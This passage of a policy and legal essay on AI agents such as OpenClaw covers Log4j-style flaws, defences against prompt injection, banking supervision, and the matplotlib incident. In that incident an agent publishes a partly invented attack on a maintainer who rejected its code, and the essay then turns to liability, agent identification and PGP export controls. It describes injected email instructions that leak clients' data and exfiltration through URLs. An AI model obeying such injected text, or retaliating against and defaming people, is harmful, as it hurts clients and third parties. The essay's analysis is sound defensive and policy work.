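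Two other studies give very different figures. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) examined Java projects on GitHub 15 months after the disclosure and found that 392 of the 973 that used Log4j's core component, or 40%, had a vulnerable version. About nine months later, the security company Veracode found the original flaw in only 2.8% of 38,278 applications that used Log4j. The figure of nearly 4,000 "still vulnerable" organisations in the headline of ITPro's *Log4j* appears to be the number that used any version of Log4j.

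Many projects on GitHub are hobbies or abandoned experiments, whereas Veracode's figures come from organisations that have their code checked. The difference suggests that organisations with security staff repaired the flaw much more thoroughly than everyone else, but it does not show that the law was the reason. A better test would compare lenders covered by the Safeguards Rule with similar companies outside it.

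### Reasonable measures when there is no complete fix

The FTC's warning could apply to OpenClaw with little change. If a company kept customer data accessible to an OpenClaw version with a known flaw, and did nothing for four months, it would be in much the same position as Equifax. OpenClaw should be easier to find than Log4j, because somebody has to install it and connect it to a model, although an employer may not know about every copy. Keeping it up to date takes more work, because the maintainers release updates so often that a company can hardly test each one on the day it appears.

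Prompt injection resembles the Log4j flaw but is harder to fix. In both cases, an attacker supplies text that the software should treat as information but instead follows as an instruction. Log4j's maintainers could stop this by switching off lookups in messages, which a logging program doesn't need. An agent has to read emails and web pages and decide what to do about them, so its developers can't switch off the dangerous part without making it useless. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls the exposure "structural" for this reason.

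A company can still limit the damage from a successful attack. American law can already take this into account, since much of the complaint against Equifax concerned what the attackers could do once they were inside. CISA's directive also let agencies use temporary protections or remove the software where no fix existed.

Suppose an accounting firm uses an OpenClaw agent to read clients' emails and arrange meetings. One email contains a hidden instruction to send other clients' tax returns to a stranger. If the firm runs the agent in an isolated environment, the agent cannot reach the rest of the firm's files. But isolation does not protect any tax returns in the mailbox, because the agent must have access to it.

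Limiting the agent's permissions helps more here. The firm could let the agent read messages and write drafts but not send anything, although the agent then couldn't confirm a meeting by itself. The firm would also have to restrict which websites the agent can open, since an agent can leak data by putting it into a web address.

The firm could instead let the agent send messages only after an employee approves them. Employees who have approved fifty harmless messages will probably stop reading them carefully, so the firm might require approval only for new recipients, attachments and irreversible actions. The employee should see the actual recipient and files, because an agent under an attacker's influence may describe them wrongly. Approval also helps against mistakes that involve no attacker, such as an agent misunderstanding a vague request and deleting the wrong folder.

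Logs let the firm find out which clients it has to inform after an attack, though they do not prevent one. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* warns that text from an attacker can also distort the logs, so the firm should keep them where the agent cannot change them. Complete logs contain clients' private data, which the firm has to protect and delete when it is no longer needed.

Nobody has established how much protection these measures give in practice. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* is a proposal and reports no tests. A regulator would therefore have trouble showing that a missing precaution caused a particular loss. It could more easily show that the firm should have known about the precautions, because authorities in Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China recommended similar ones in 2026. Their advice is not binding, but it could serve as evidence of what a careful organisation does.

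Which measures are reasonable also depends on the data the agent can access. An agent that books meeting rooms may need little more than its own account. For an agent with access to medical records, the only reasonable measure may be to remove that access until its developers better protect it against prompt injection.

### Supervisors' questions to banks

Banking supervisors can question banks before a breach occurs. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that American regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

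*US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the regulators also asked what limits banks set for their agents, whether people still made the key decisions, and how a bank would shut an agent down. These questions closely match limited permissions and human approval. They apply equally to an agent a bank bought from Microsoft and one an employee built with free code. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and the American agencies declined to comment.

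The European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against cyberattacks that use AI. Supervisors are also asking eurozone banks to map where they use AI, including through suppliers, so they can switch systems off and restart them safely. When the Log4j flaw was disclosed in 2021, many organisations had no such map of where they used the software and spent the first days looking for copies. The Bank of England wants the largest banks to review backup systems that are fully separate from their main ones, but would rather work with banks than write new rules.

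American regulators have not settled on the right answers. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical because the technology changes so quickly, but that banks still have to deal with the risks.

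That approach avoids rules that would be out of date within months. But a bank may not know whether its precautions are sufficient until an examiner objects, and two examiners may disagree. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have tried to reduce this problem. Their umbrella group has published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

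Asking questions also achieves little if examiners cannot follow up. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to formally criticise a bank.

### Small businesses and private users

Supervision works for banks because the authority knows every bank, can demand documents, and can restrict the business of any that refuses. A bank also gains little by switching to a fork or another model provider, because its duties concern its customers and their data, whatever software it uses. The most likely gap in supervision, as with China's workplace bans, is employees' use of private agents.

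Most companies have no such supervisor. The accounting firm has to protect its clients' data, and in the EU the GDPR would require it to take security measures appropriate to the risk. But no examiner checks its agent, and an authority will probably learn of the agent only after a client complains or the firm reports a breach. A small firm may also have nobody who can set up an isolated environment. It could pay for a hosted version with safer settings, and it would then have a vendor to complain to.

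These laws mostly do not cover private users. Someone who lets OpenClaw manage their own calendar is not engaged in commerce, so Section 5 of the FTC Act does not apply, and the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. If the agent harms somebody else, the victim may be able to claim compensation, but no authority checks the agent's settings beforehand.

Duties on companies can still protect some private users indirectly. If a hijacked agent tries to pay a stranger from its user's account, the bank can ask the user to confirm the payment on a separate device. EU law already requires banks to check the customer's identity in two independent ways for most online payments. This protection fails if the agent can also read the confirmation codes, which may be the case when a user has linked their text messages to OpenClaw.

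## Liability of the person who runs an agent: the matplotlib incident

On 11 February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. No authority supervised the person who ran the agent, so Shambaugh's main remedy was to sue for compensation, as anyone harmed by a stranger can. He does not appear to have done so, but the incident helps show whom a victim could sue and where the claim might fail.

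### What happened to Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month. He described the incident in four blog posts, the first of which appears in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Matplotlib's maintainers were receiving so much poor AI-written code that they had begun to require a human who understood each contribution. When an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster, Shambaugh closed the request. He explained in the second post that he had written up the task as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have.

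The agent then searched the web for information about Shambaugh and wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice. It invented some of the details. It later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica also published an article about the incident with quotes from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

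At first nobody knew who the deployer was. According to Shambaugh's third post, GitHub's activity records showed that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. No one could have steered it the whole time, but someone could have stepped in at any point.

The deployer came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. According to the fourth post, which is also in the AI Incident Database, they called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog often about its work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually told it to reply on its own. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and that when the agent reported the angry reactions, they only told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind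 the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology, which began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". They did not explain why they had left the agent running for six more days.

The deployer had followed some of the usual security advice by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine and giving it separate accounts, much as the authorities in Singapore and mainland China recommended. These precautions protected the deployer's data but did not protect Shambaugh.

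OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. It is unclear which lines the deployer wrote and which the agent added. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the deployer had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent. These are his own estimates, and nobody can check the deployer's statement. But in all three scenarios, a court could hold a person responsible.

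### The argument that nobody can be accountable

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". It defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, and may face consequences. It argues that if nobody can fill that role, better standards and more audits will not help.

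The researchers drew on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, originally conducted for a broader project. Thirteen of the interviewees had a technical background and seven a legal one. The researchers identified 20 conditions that hinder accountability and turned each into a diagnostic question. They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. They did not detect the other three: people deferring uncritically to the system, claims that it is too complex to govern, and pressure to make a profit.

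The figure of 17 sounds worse than it is. Several of the conditions concern the software itself, which, like a car, is not a legal person and cannot learn from punishment. One interviewee, a computer science professor, pointed out that when a dog bites someone, the victim sues the owner. Other conditions are weaker obstacles than they appear. The researchers count the MIT licence's disclaimer of liability several times, but Shambaugh never agreed to that licence. They also treat the absence of legal action as a sign that no one could be held legally responsible, but Shambaugh may not have wanted to sue.

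The deployer is the hardest part of the case for Nguyen and colleagues' argument. They write that this person was unidentifiable for over a week. Shambaugh also wrote at first that finding out whose computer an agent runs on was impossible. But a month later, in an interview recorded in Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he described a way to do it: a subpoena to GitHub for the account's email address, then another to the email provider, and so on. Courts already have this procedure, so "unidentified" would have been more accurate, though the process might be slow and might fail.

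Nguyen and colleagues partly accept this. They place their conditions on a scale from practically solvable to conceptually impossible, and say that even at the impossible end the law can make humans liable regardless of fault or restrict the use of such systems. Their argument is strongest against holding the agent itself accountable, which no legal system does. For a victim, the practical question is which of the people and companies behind the agent would have to pay.

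### Defamation and negligence claims against the deployer

The obvious claim is defamation. In the United States, Shambaugh would have to prove that the post made a false statement of fact about him to other people, that it harmed his reputation, and that the deployer was at fault. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it.

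Most of the post would not meet the first requirement, because it speculated about Shambaugh's motives and courts generally treat such speculation as opinion. Shambaugh told Weiss that he did not consider the post libellous, because the untrue parts were not seriously defaming. The claim would therefore probably fail even if a human had written every word. English law favours claimants on one point, since the defendant has to prove that a statement is true, but the claimant must show serious harm to their reputation.

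If the agent had instead invented a criminal conviction, the deployer would presumably answer that they had never read the post. That defence is weak against a private person's claim, because under American law people can publish something through carelessness as well as on purpose. Someone who tells an agent to blog often and to respond without asking has arguably been careless in this way. Leaving the post online after hearing of the complaints would make their position worse. But the defence would be much stronger if the court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, because it is hard to prove that someone had serious doubts about a text they had not read.

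Negligence requires a duty of care towards the victim, a breach of it, and a loss that the breach caused. The breach looks fairly easy to show, since the deployer let the agent publish under its own account without review. Foreseeability is harder to show. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind, so the deployer could argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to attack a reviewer. Later deployers will find this harder to argue because the incident was widely reported.

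The kind of loss may be a bigger problem for a negligence claim. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for hurt feelings or purely financial losses, and they dislike claimants using negligence to get around the limits of defamation law. The claim would be stronger if an agent had wiped a stranger's hard drive.

### California's law against blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars deployers from arguing in their defence that an agent caused harm autonomously. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts, a law firm.

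Legislators acted mostly as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It mentioned one failed attempt, by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly promised a customer a discount on a flight to a funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

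The claimant must still prove as much as before the law. Business groups had worried that it might stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault, but the final text expressly allows such evidence. In a Californian court, the person who ran MJ Rathbun could not argue that the agent had done it alone, but could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The second argument directs attention to what that person knew and did, including the contents of the personality file and the instruction to respond without asking, though a jury may find the two arguments much the same.

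The law clearly covers a deployer, who uses AI. It may not cover OpenClaw's authors, because its definition of AI is similar to the one in the EU's AI Act, and OpenClaw's code alone probably does not meet it.

### Claims against the authors, the model provider and the host

A victim who cannot find the deployer may instead sue OpenClaw's developers, who are easy to identify. Shambaugh could argue that they designed the software carelessly, since they told the agent in the default personality file that it was becoming someone and invited it to rewrite the file. He would have to show that the developers owed a duty to strangers, that a reasonable developer would have chosen another default, and that the default led to the attack. The last would be the hardest to show, because this agent's file differed from the default and the deployer had decided to let the agent publish without approval.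 A court might also hesitate to impose a duty on people who gave their software away, especially if thousands of others use it without harming anyone.

To bring a claim against a model provider, Shambaugh would first have to show which provider's model produced the post. He could not do this without the agent's logs, because the deployer switched between several companies' models so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. He would then have to prove that the provider failed to take reasonable precautions, or that the model was a defective product. He noted that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks when asked through their own websites, which might help him show that a precaution was available. But a provider that receives a request for a blog post may be unable to tell that its subject is a private person or that the details are false. In 2025 a Georgia court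 ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the claimant had suffered no damage. Only one person had read those statements, and he did not believe them, so the ruling is a weak guide to cases where an agent publishes a text to the world.

GitHub hosted the agent's blog. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives hosts broad immunity for content that someone else provides, so a claim against GitHub would very probably fail. It is unsettled whether a model provider has the same immunity, because its model generates the words. In the EU, a notice would probably not have made GitHub liable either, because the victim, Shambaugh, did not consider the post libellous. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

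### Software as a product in the EU

All these claims require the victim to show that somebody was careless or worse. The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong. It covers products first supplied or put into service after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, which the EU corrected in May). A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

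Software now counts as a product, whether users install it or reach it over the internet. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider factors including its cybersecurity and its ability to learn after sale. The European Parliament and Council add in the recitals that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, and that a warning does not make a defective product safe. Both points would matter for an agent that edits its own personality file.

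The Directive does not apply to open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it does not cover the free version of OpenClaw. The manufacturer's duties in the Cyber Resilience Act have the same exception. However, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. If a flaw in OpenClaw's code caused Microsoft Scout to injure someone, that person could claim from Microsoft, but neither the injured person nor Microsoft could use the Directive to claim from the foundation.

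A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be difficult for someone who has never seen the product's logs, so the Directive allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulties in proving it and shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

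The rule on third parties may be just as important for agents. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced when somebody else contributed to the damage. If an attacker hid an instruction in an email and a defective agent followed it, the manufacturer could not deduct the attacker's share. It could try to reduce its liability by showing that the victim was at fault, for instance for switching off a safeguard.

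The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a product can come under the rules when someone first uses it commercially. An accounting firm that builds an agent from OpenClaw, a model and its own skills might therefore be the agent's manufacturer without realising it. The firm would answer that installing free software is not developing a product, which is persuasive if the firm changed the software very little. Private users do not face the risk of being treated as manufacturers in this way because they have no commercial activity.

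### Which harms count

The Directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for work

This list covers only some of the things that go wrong with agents. If a commercial agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them, but would have no loss if a free backup existed. The 1985 directive had a €500 threshold for property damage, which has been removed (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so small claims are possible. But a deleted folder that its owner used for both work and private life is not covered.

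The Directive does not cover damage to someone's reputation by itself. Even if a company had sold MJ Rathbun as a finished product, Shambaugh could have used the Directive only if the attack had caused him a medically recognised illness. It also excludes leaked data, discrimination and purely financial losses, although victims can still rely on other laws. The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list could not claim compensation under the Directive.

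### National laws and the missing AI liability rules

Member states must have national laws implementing the Directive in place by 9 December 2026. According to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the new rules in Germany apply from that day to apps, other software and AI systems, and consumers can claim for lost data.

Austria, Steinberger's home country, is late in implementing the Directive. Januschewsky reports that consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and that by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament. A directive binds only states, so until Austria implements this one, a victim there cannot normally rely on it directly against a company. Austrian courts will have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A victim who loses out may also have a claim against the state for the delay.

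Even when fully transposed, the Directive does little about a careless deployer who is not a manufacturer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault and causation easier to prove in AI cases, including against users of high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

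### When a deployer is responsible for personal data

The GDPR fills part of the gap by covering the privacy harms that product liability leaves out. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A business that connects an agent to its customers' emails makes both decisions, so it is a controller. The Dutch authority had already pointed out that using open-source software does not change this. OpenClaw's maintainers are not normally controllers, since they do not decide whose emails an agent reads.

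The model provider's role depends on its terms. If it handles the text only on the deployer's instructions, it is a processor, with fewer duties. If it also uses the text for its own purposes, such as training new models, it is a controller for that use.

If a prompt injection made the accounting firm's agent leak clients' tax returns, the clients could claim compensation from the firm for financial loss and distress. They would have to prove a breach of the GDPR, actual damage and a link between the two, but the damage would not have to be serious. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a controller has to prove its security was appropriate, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. The firm would have to explain why an agent that reads strangers' emails could also send out tax returns. Public authorities enforce similar security duties, but clients can get compensation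 only through a claim of this kind.

Private deployers can often rely on the GDPR's household exemption. It covers a user who asks OpenClaw to move a meeting with their accountant, even though the agent processes the accountant's name and email address. The exemption stops applying when the user runs the agent for a small business, even from the same laptop and mailbox.

The household exemption also does not cover publication to the general public. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer was not engaged in a household activity when she put information about her colleagues on a public web page, because anyone on the internet could read it. The person who ran MJ Rathbun was in a similar position, having told the agent to write a public blog. That person is probably a controller, because they chose the purpose of the blog and the software that wrote it,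 though they could argue that they never decided to process Shambaugh's data.

Shambaugh might still not have had a claim. The GDPR may not apply if neither he nor the deployer was in the EU, and nobody has published where the deployer lives. National laws also make exceptions to protect journalism and free expression, and a blog post about how a software project treats contributors might fall under those exceptions.

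### Finding the deployer

Most of these claims are of little use unless the claimant can identify the defendant. GitHub required only a valid email address to open the agent's account. An American claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for subpoenas to identify them, but many courts protect anonymous speech by first requiring evidence that the claim could succeed. Shambaugh would probably have failed at this stage, since he did not believe the post was libellous.

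A stronger claim might succeed if the victim can trace the agent to its deployer. The deployer used several model providers, which limited what each could see but may also have left several billing records. Someone who ran an open-weight model at home would leave no such records. A victim would also have to pay a lawyer to trace the deployer, which isn't worthwhile for a loss as small as a place in a gym class.

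Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners, with platforms responsible for enforcing them. Researchers have proposed identifiers for agents since at least 2024, and the OpenClaw Foundation has a council on the subject. The proposals differ in what they reveal. A simple label tells people that they are dealing with an AI agent. MJ Rathbun's profile already did this, and it helped Shambaugh because he realised that no angry person was about to come to his home, but it did not tell him who ran the agent.

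A traceable identifier would work more like a car's number plate. The agent would display a number when it posts or sends messages. A registrar would know who had registered the number but would disclose the name only under a court order. Platforms could refuse automated accounts without a number. Shambaugh could then have used the number to seek the deployer's name through a court, and the public would still not have learned it.

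Dishonest deployers could get round this by removing the number from a fork, registering with false documents, or stealing somebody else's identifier. The simplest way would be to let the agent pass as a human, because no platform can demand a number from an agent it does not recognise as one.

This last route also raises the most serious privacy objection. To catch agents without a number, a platform would have to check whether its other users were human, most obviously by asking everyone for proof of identity. People who criticise their government or look for help with an abusive partner have good reasons not to provide it. A registry of agent owners would also be a tempting target for hackers and governments that want to find their critics.

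A legislator could limit the harm from an identifier requirement by applying it only to agents that publish or make contracts through their own accounts. An agent that sorts its owner's mail would not need an identifier. The registrar could keep a verified name and contact address without seeing anything the agent does. Such a rule would catch a careless experimenter like the person behind MJ Rathbun, who used separate accounts and did not hide that an AI was posting. It would do much less against someone who planned an attack.

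### Inability to pay and insurance

Even if the deployer is found, they may be unable to pay damages. A company at least has assets to lose, but a student with a rented server may not have enough money for even a modest award. Household liability insurance covers some accidents, but policies often exclude deliberate acts. Many also cover only injury and property damage, so they might not pay for harm to someone's reputation.

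Insurers need to estimate how often agents cause harm and how much it costs. Shambaugh told Weiss, who edits a magazine for actuaries, that he thought this would be hard because agents are so new and give one person so much leverage. He also said that insurers need rules on who is responsible before they can offer much cover, and that in their place he would push for such rules. He doubted that payouts could keep up if cases took years while agents caused harm in hours.

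A state could require people who run agents to have insurance, as it does for drivers. This works for cars because the police can look up a number plate and see whether the owner is insured. Without a register of agents, only people who were already careful would be likely to buy a policy. A requirement for businesses that run agents would be easier to check, since regulators and customers can ask to see the insurance certificate.

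Victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers in the EU can claim from a national guarantee fund. The Product Liability Directive similarly lets member states use or create a scheme, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot obtain compensation because nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent. It is doubtful whether this provision covers free software, which the Directive otherwise excludes, but a state could create such a fund under its own law.

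Model providers and cloud hosts would be the easiest to charge for the fund, since they already bill most people who run agents. They would pass the cost on to careful and careless users alike, and people who run open-weight models at home would pay nothing. The fund would also need proof that an agent had caused the harm, so that it didn't pay for anonymous insults written by people. After paying a victim, it could pursue the deployer, with more money for lawyers and subpoenas than Shambaugh would have had.

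## Acting against authors: PGP and encryption export controls

The people who write free software are often easier to find than the people who run it. Steinberger's name was public from the start, while the person behind MJ Rathbun is still anonymous. An authority might therefore try to stop the authors from publishing. The United States tried this with encryption in the 1990s, when its export rules treated strong encryption software as a munition.

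### How PGP left the country

The American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) to encrypt email. It used public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. In 1991 the US Senate was considering a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read the traffic. The resolution would not have been binding, but Zimmermann feared that a ban on strong encryption would follow, so he hurried to give PGP away first.

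Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls sending PGP to two friends on 5 June 1991. One posted it on Peacenet, a network for political activists that people abroad could use. The other, Kelly Goen, uploaded it to many American bulletin boards and to a newsgroup on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet post "US only". This was only a label and did not control where the post went, though Zimmermann thought it did.

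Volunteers around the world soon offered to help, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released version 2.0, which ran on several kinds of computer and in about ten languages. By late 1994 very little of his original code remained, so stopping him would have removed only one of many authors.

The US Customs Service took an interest in PGP shortly after version 2.0 came out. Exporting software with strong encryption required a licence from the State Department, which rarely granted one. From 1993 to 1996, investigators and federal prosecutors examined whether Zimmermann had broken this rule. *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, written for a later lawsuit, describes how customs officers questioned him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and refused his requests for a lawyer. In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charges or explanation, so no court decided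 whether giving the program to two friends in his own country counted as exporting it.

The investigation frightened those involved and cost Zimmermann thousands of dollars in legal defence. In *Author's preface to the book* (1995), Zimmermann thanked several contributors but left out Hal Finney, who had worked on version 2.0. He later explained that he did this because Finney lived within easy reach of American prosecutors. Zimmermann also thought the case had made PGP more popular by attracting the press and giving the program a "forbidden" flavour. He was hardly neutral, but the investigation clearly did not stop PGP from spreading.

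### A book and a scanner

The export controls barely applied to paper. The State Department had cleared *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained source code. When the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a floppy disk with essentially the same code, the government classified the disk as a defence article. Karn sued, and his case later went back to a lower court, according to a comparison of encryption cases from Harvard's Belfer Center.

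Zimmermann took advantage of this difference. In March 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a $55 book, in a font that a scanner could read. In January the publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was free of export controls. It later wrote that it would go ahead unless it heard back within ten days. It received no answer, and Zimmermann heard informally that the agencies involved could not agree.

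By September, Hortmann (1995), a mathematician in Bremen, was describing in *new source of PGP sourcecode* how to rebuild PGP by scanning the book. The book's foreword warned that exporting it might be illegal, but Hortmann noted that international book distributors did not seem to care.

New rules in December 1996 moved export control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. They exempted printed source code but still covered the same code on a disk or a website. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

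PGP Inc. tested these rules in 1997 by printing the source code of version 5 as a 6,000-page book in 12 volumes. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, Norwegian activist Stale Schumacher and others had the volumes brought to Norway and scanned them. Schumacher said the company had no part in this. But in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Hoffman (2020), then a senior employee, recalls secretly packing a copy for export and giving it to another activist, Lucky Green, to mail. The Commerce Department investigated, but two weeks after meeting the company's lawyer, it told him that selling a book was legal.

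The volunteers scanned thousands of pages solely to stay within the law. Before they finished, an electronic copy of version 5, presumably exported illegally, was already on a Dutch server. That summer a government lawyer nevertheless told a court that foreigners could not successfully retype or scan encryption code, according to Green (1997), who attended the hearing. Green was a committed opponent of the controls and, if Hoffman is right, had just mailed the box himself.

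The controls were more effective against companies. A business with customers and offices in the United States could not risk uploading its product to a newsgroup. Software vendors told the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, that they were effectively at the mercy of the export regulators. Although the rules failed to stop a free program from spreading, they may well have kept strong encryption out of some American products sold abroad.

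### Bernstein's argument

Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, a scientific paper about it, and instructions in English. It later said the paper was exempt.

Bernstein sued in February 1995 and won in the district court. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that result by two votes to one. The majority's argument, which Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, set out, has five steps:

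1. Programmers write source code for people to read, and cryptographers use it to explain their methods precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It is therefore expression, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.
2. The rules required a licence before a cryptographer could export source code, and they counted most publication on the internet as export. They therefore restrained expression before publication.
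3. The Constitution allows a licensing system of this kind only with strict safeguards. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, and a disappointed applicant must be able to go to court promptly.
4. The export rules lacked both safeguards. The 90-day limit on decisions no longer applied once officials referred an application to the President, and no court could review the final refusal. Officials could also refuse a licence on the vague ground that an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy.
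5. The licence requirement was therefore unconstitutional.

The second step covers more than the word "export" suggests. Even someone who wanted only American readers needed a licence to put code on a website, unless they took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it.

The third step has an exception. The government can stop a publication if it proves that the publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. It did not try to prove this. It was concerned that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would gradually become harder to overhear as encryption spread.

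### The reply that code is a device

The government concentrated on the first step. It hardly disputed that cryptographers use source code to convey ideas, but it argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying any information to the user. It said the rules targeted this function, not the ideas.

Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine follows. She also denied that expression loses its protection merely because it has a function. Computers would soon respond to spoken commands, she wrote, and this should not give the government power to license speech.

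Fletcher's first answer is not very convincing, because compiling a finished program may take only a few keystrokes. Her second is much better, but it shows only that code has some protection, not how much.

Judge Nelson, who dissented, considered exporting encryption code more like conduct than speech. He pointed out that most people who obtain such code never read it and just want to keep their messages secret. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful when applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone. Judge Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

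The facts helped Bernstein, because Snuffle could not encrypt anything until somebody added a part he had left out, and he had written it partly to show that the export rules were absurd. Nelson's description fits PGP much better, since it was a finished program that people used all over the world. Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow. The court did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code.

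### What became of the two cases

The Bernstein ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) sent the case to a larger panel of the court and withdrew the May opinion, so it isn't binding precedent. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports that the larger panel never heard the case, which went back to the district court.

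By then the government had changed its rules, and Bernstein was challenging the new ones. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, says that a government lawyer told the court in October 2002 that the government would not enforce several parts of the new rules. McCullagh (2003) reported that the judge dismissed the case a year later, after these assurances. Bernstein had won four decisions against the earlier rules, but no other court has to follow those decisions.

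The second case has lasted better. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him the export rules covered four of the five programs he submitted. It said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need a licence to export it in electronic form.

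A district court ruled against Junger, holding that the First Amendment did not protect such code. On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for a region that includes Ohio, reversed that ruling. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

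The court did not strike down the export rules. They had just changed, so it sent the case back for a judge to examine the new version. Martin wrote that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce the harm directly and materially. National security can outweigh free speech, but the evidence did not settle whether it did so here.

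*Junger* is the better guide to later software because the court never withdrew it and because it requires the government to show that a restriction would work. That would have been somewhat difficult with PGP, which people abroad could already download or scan from a book.

### Publication with notice

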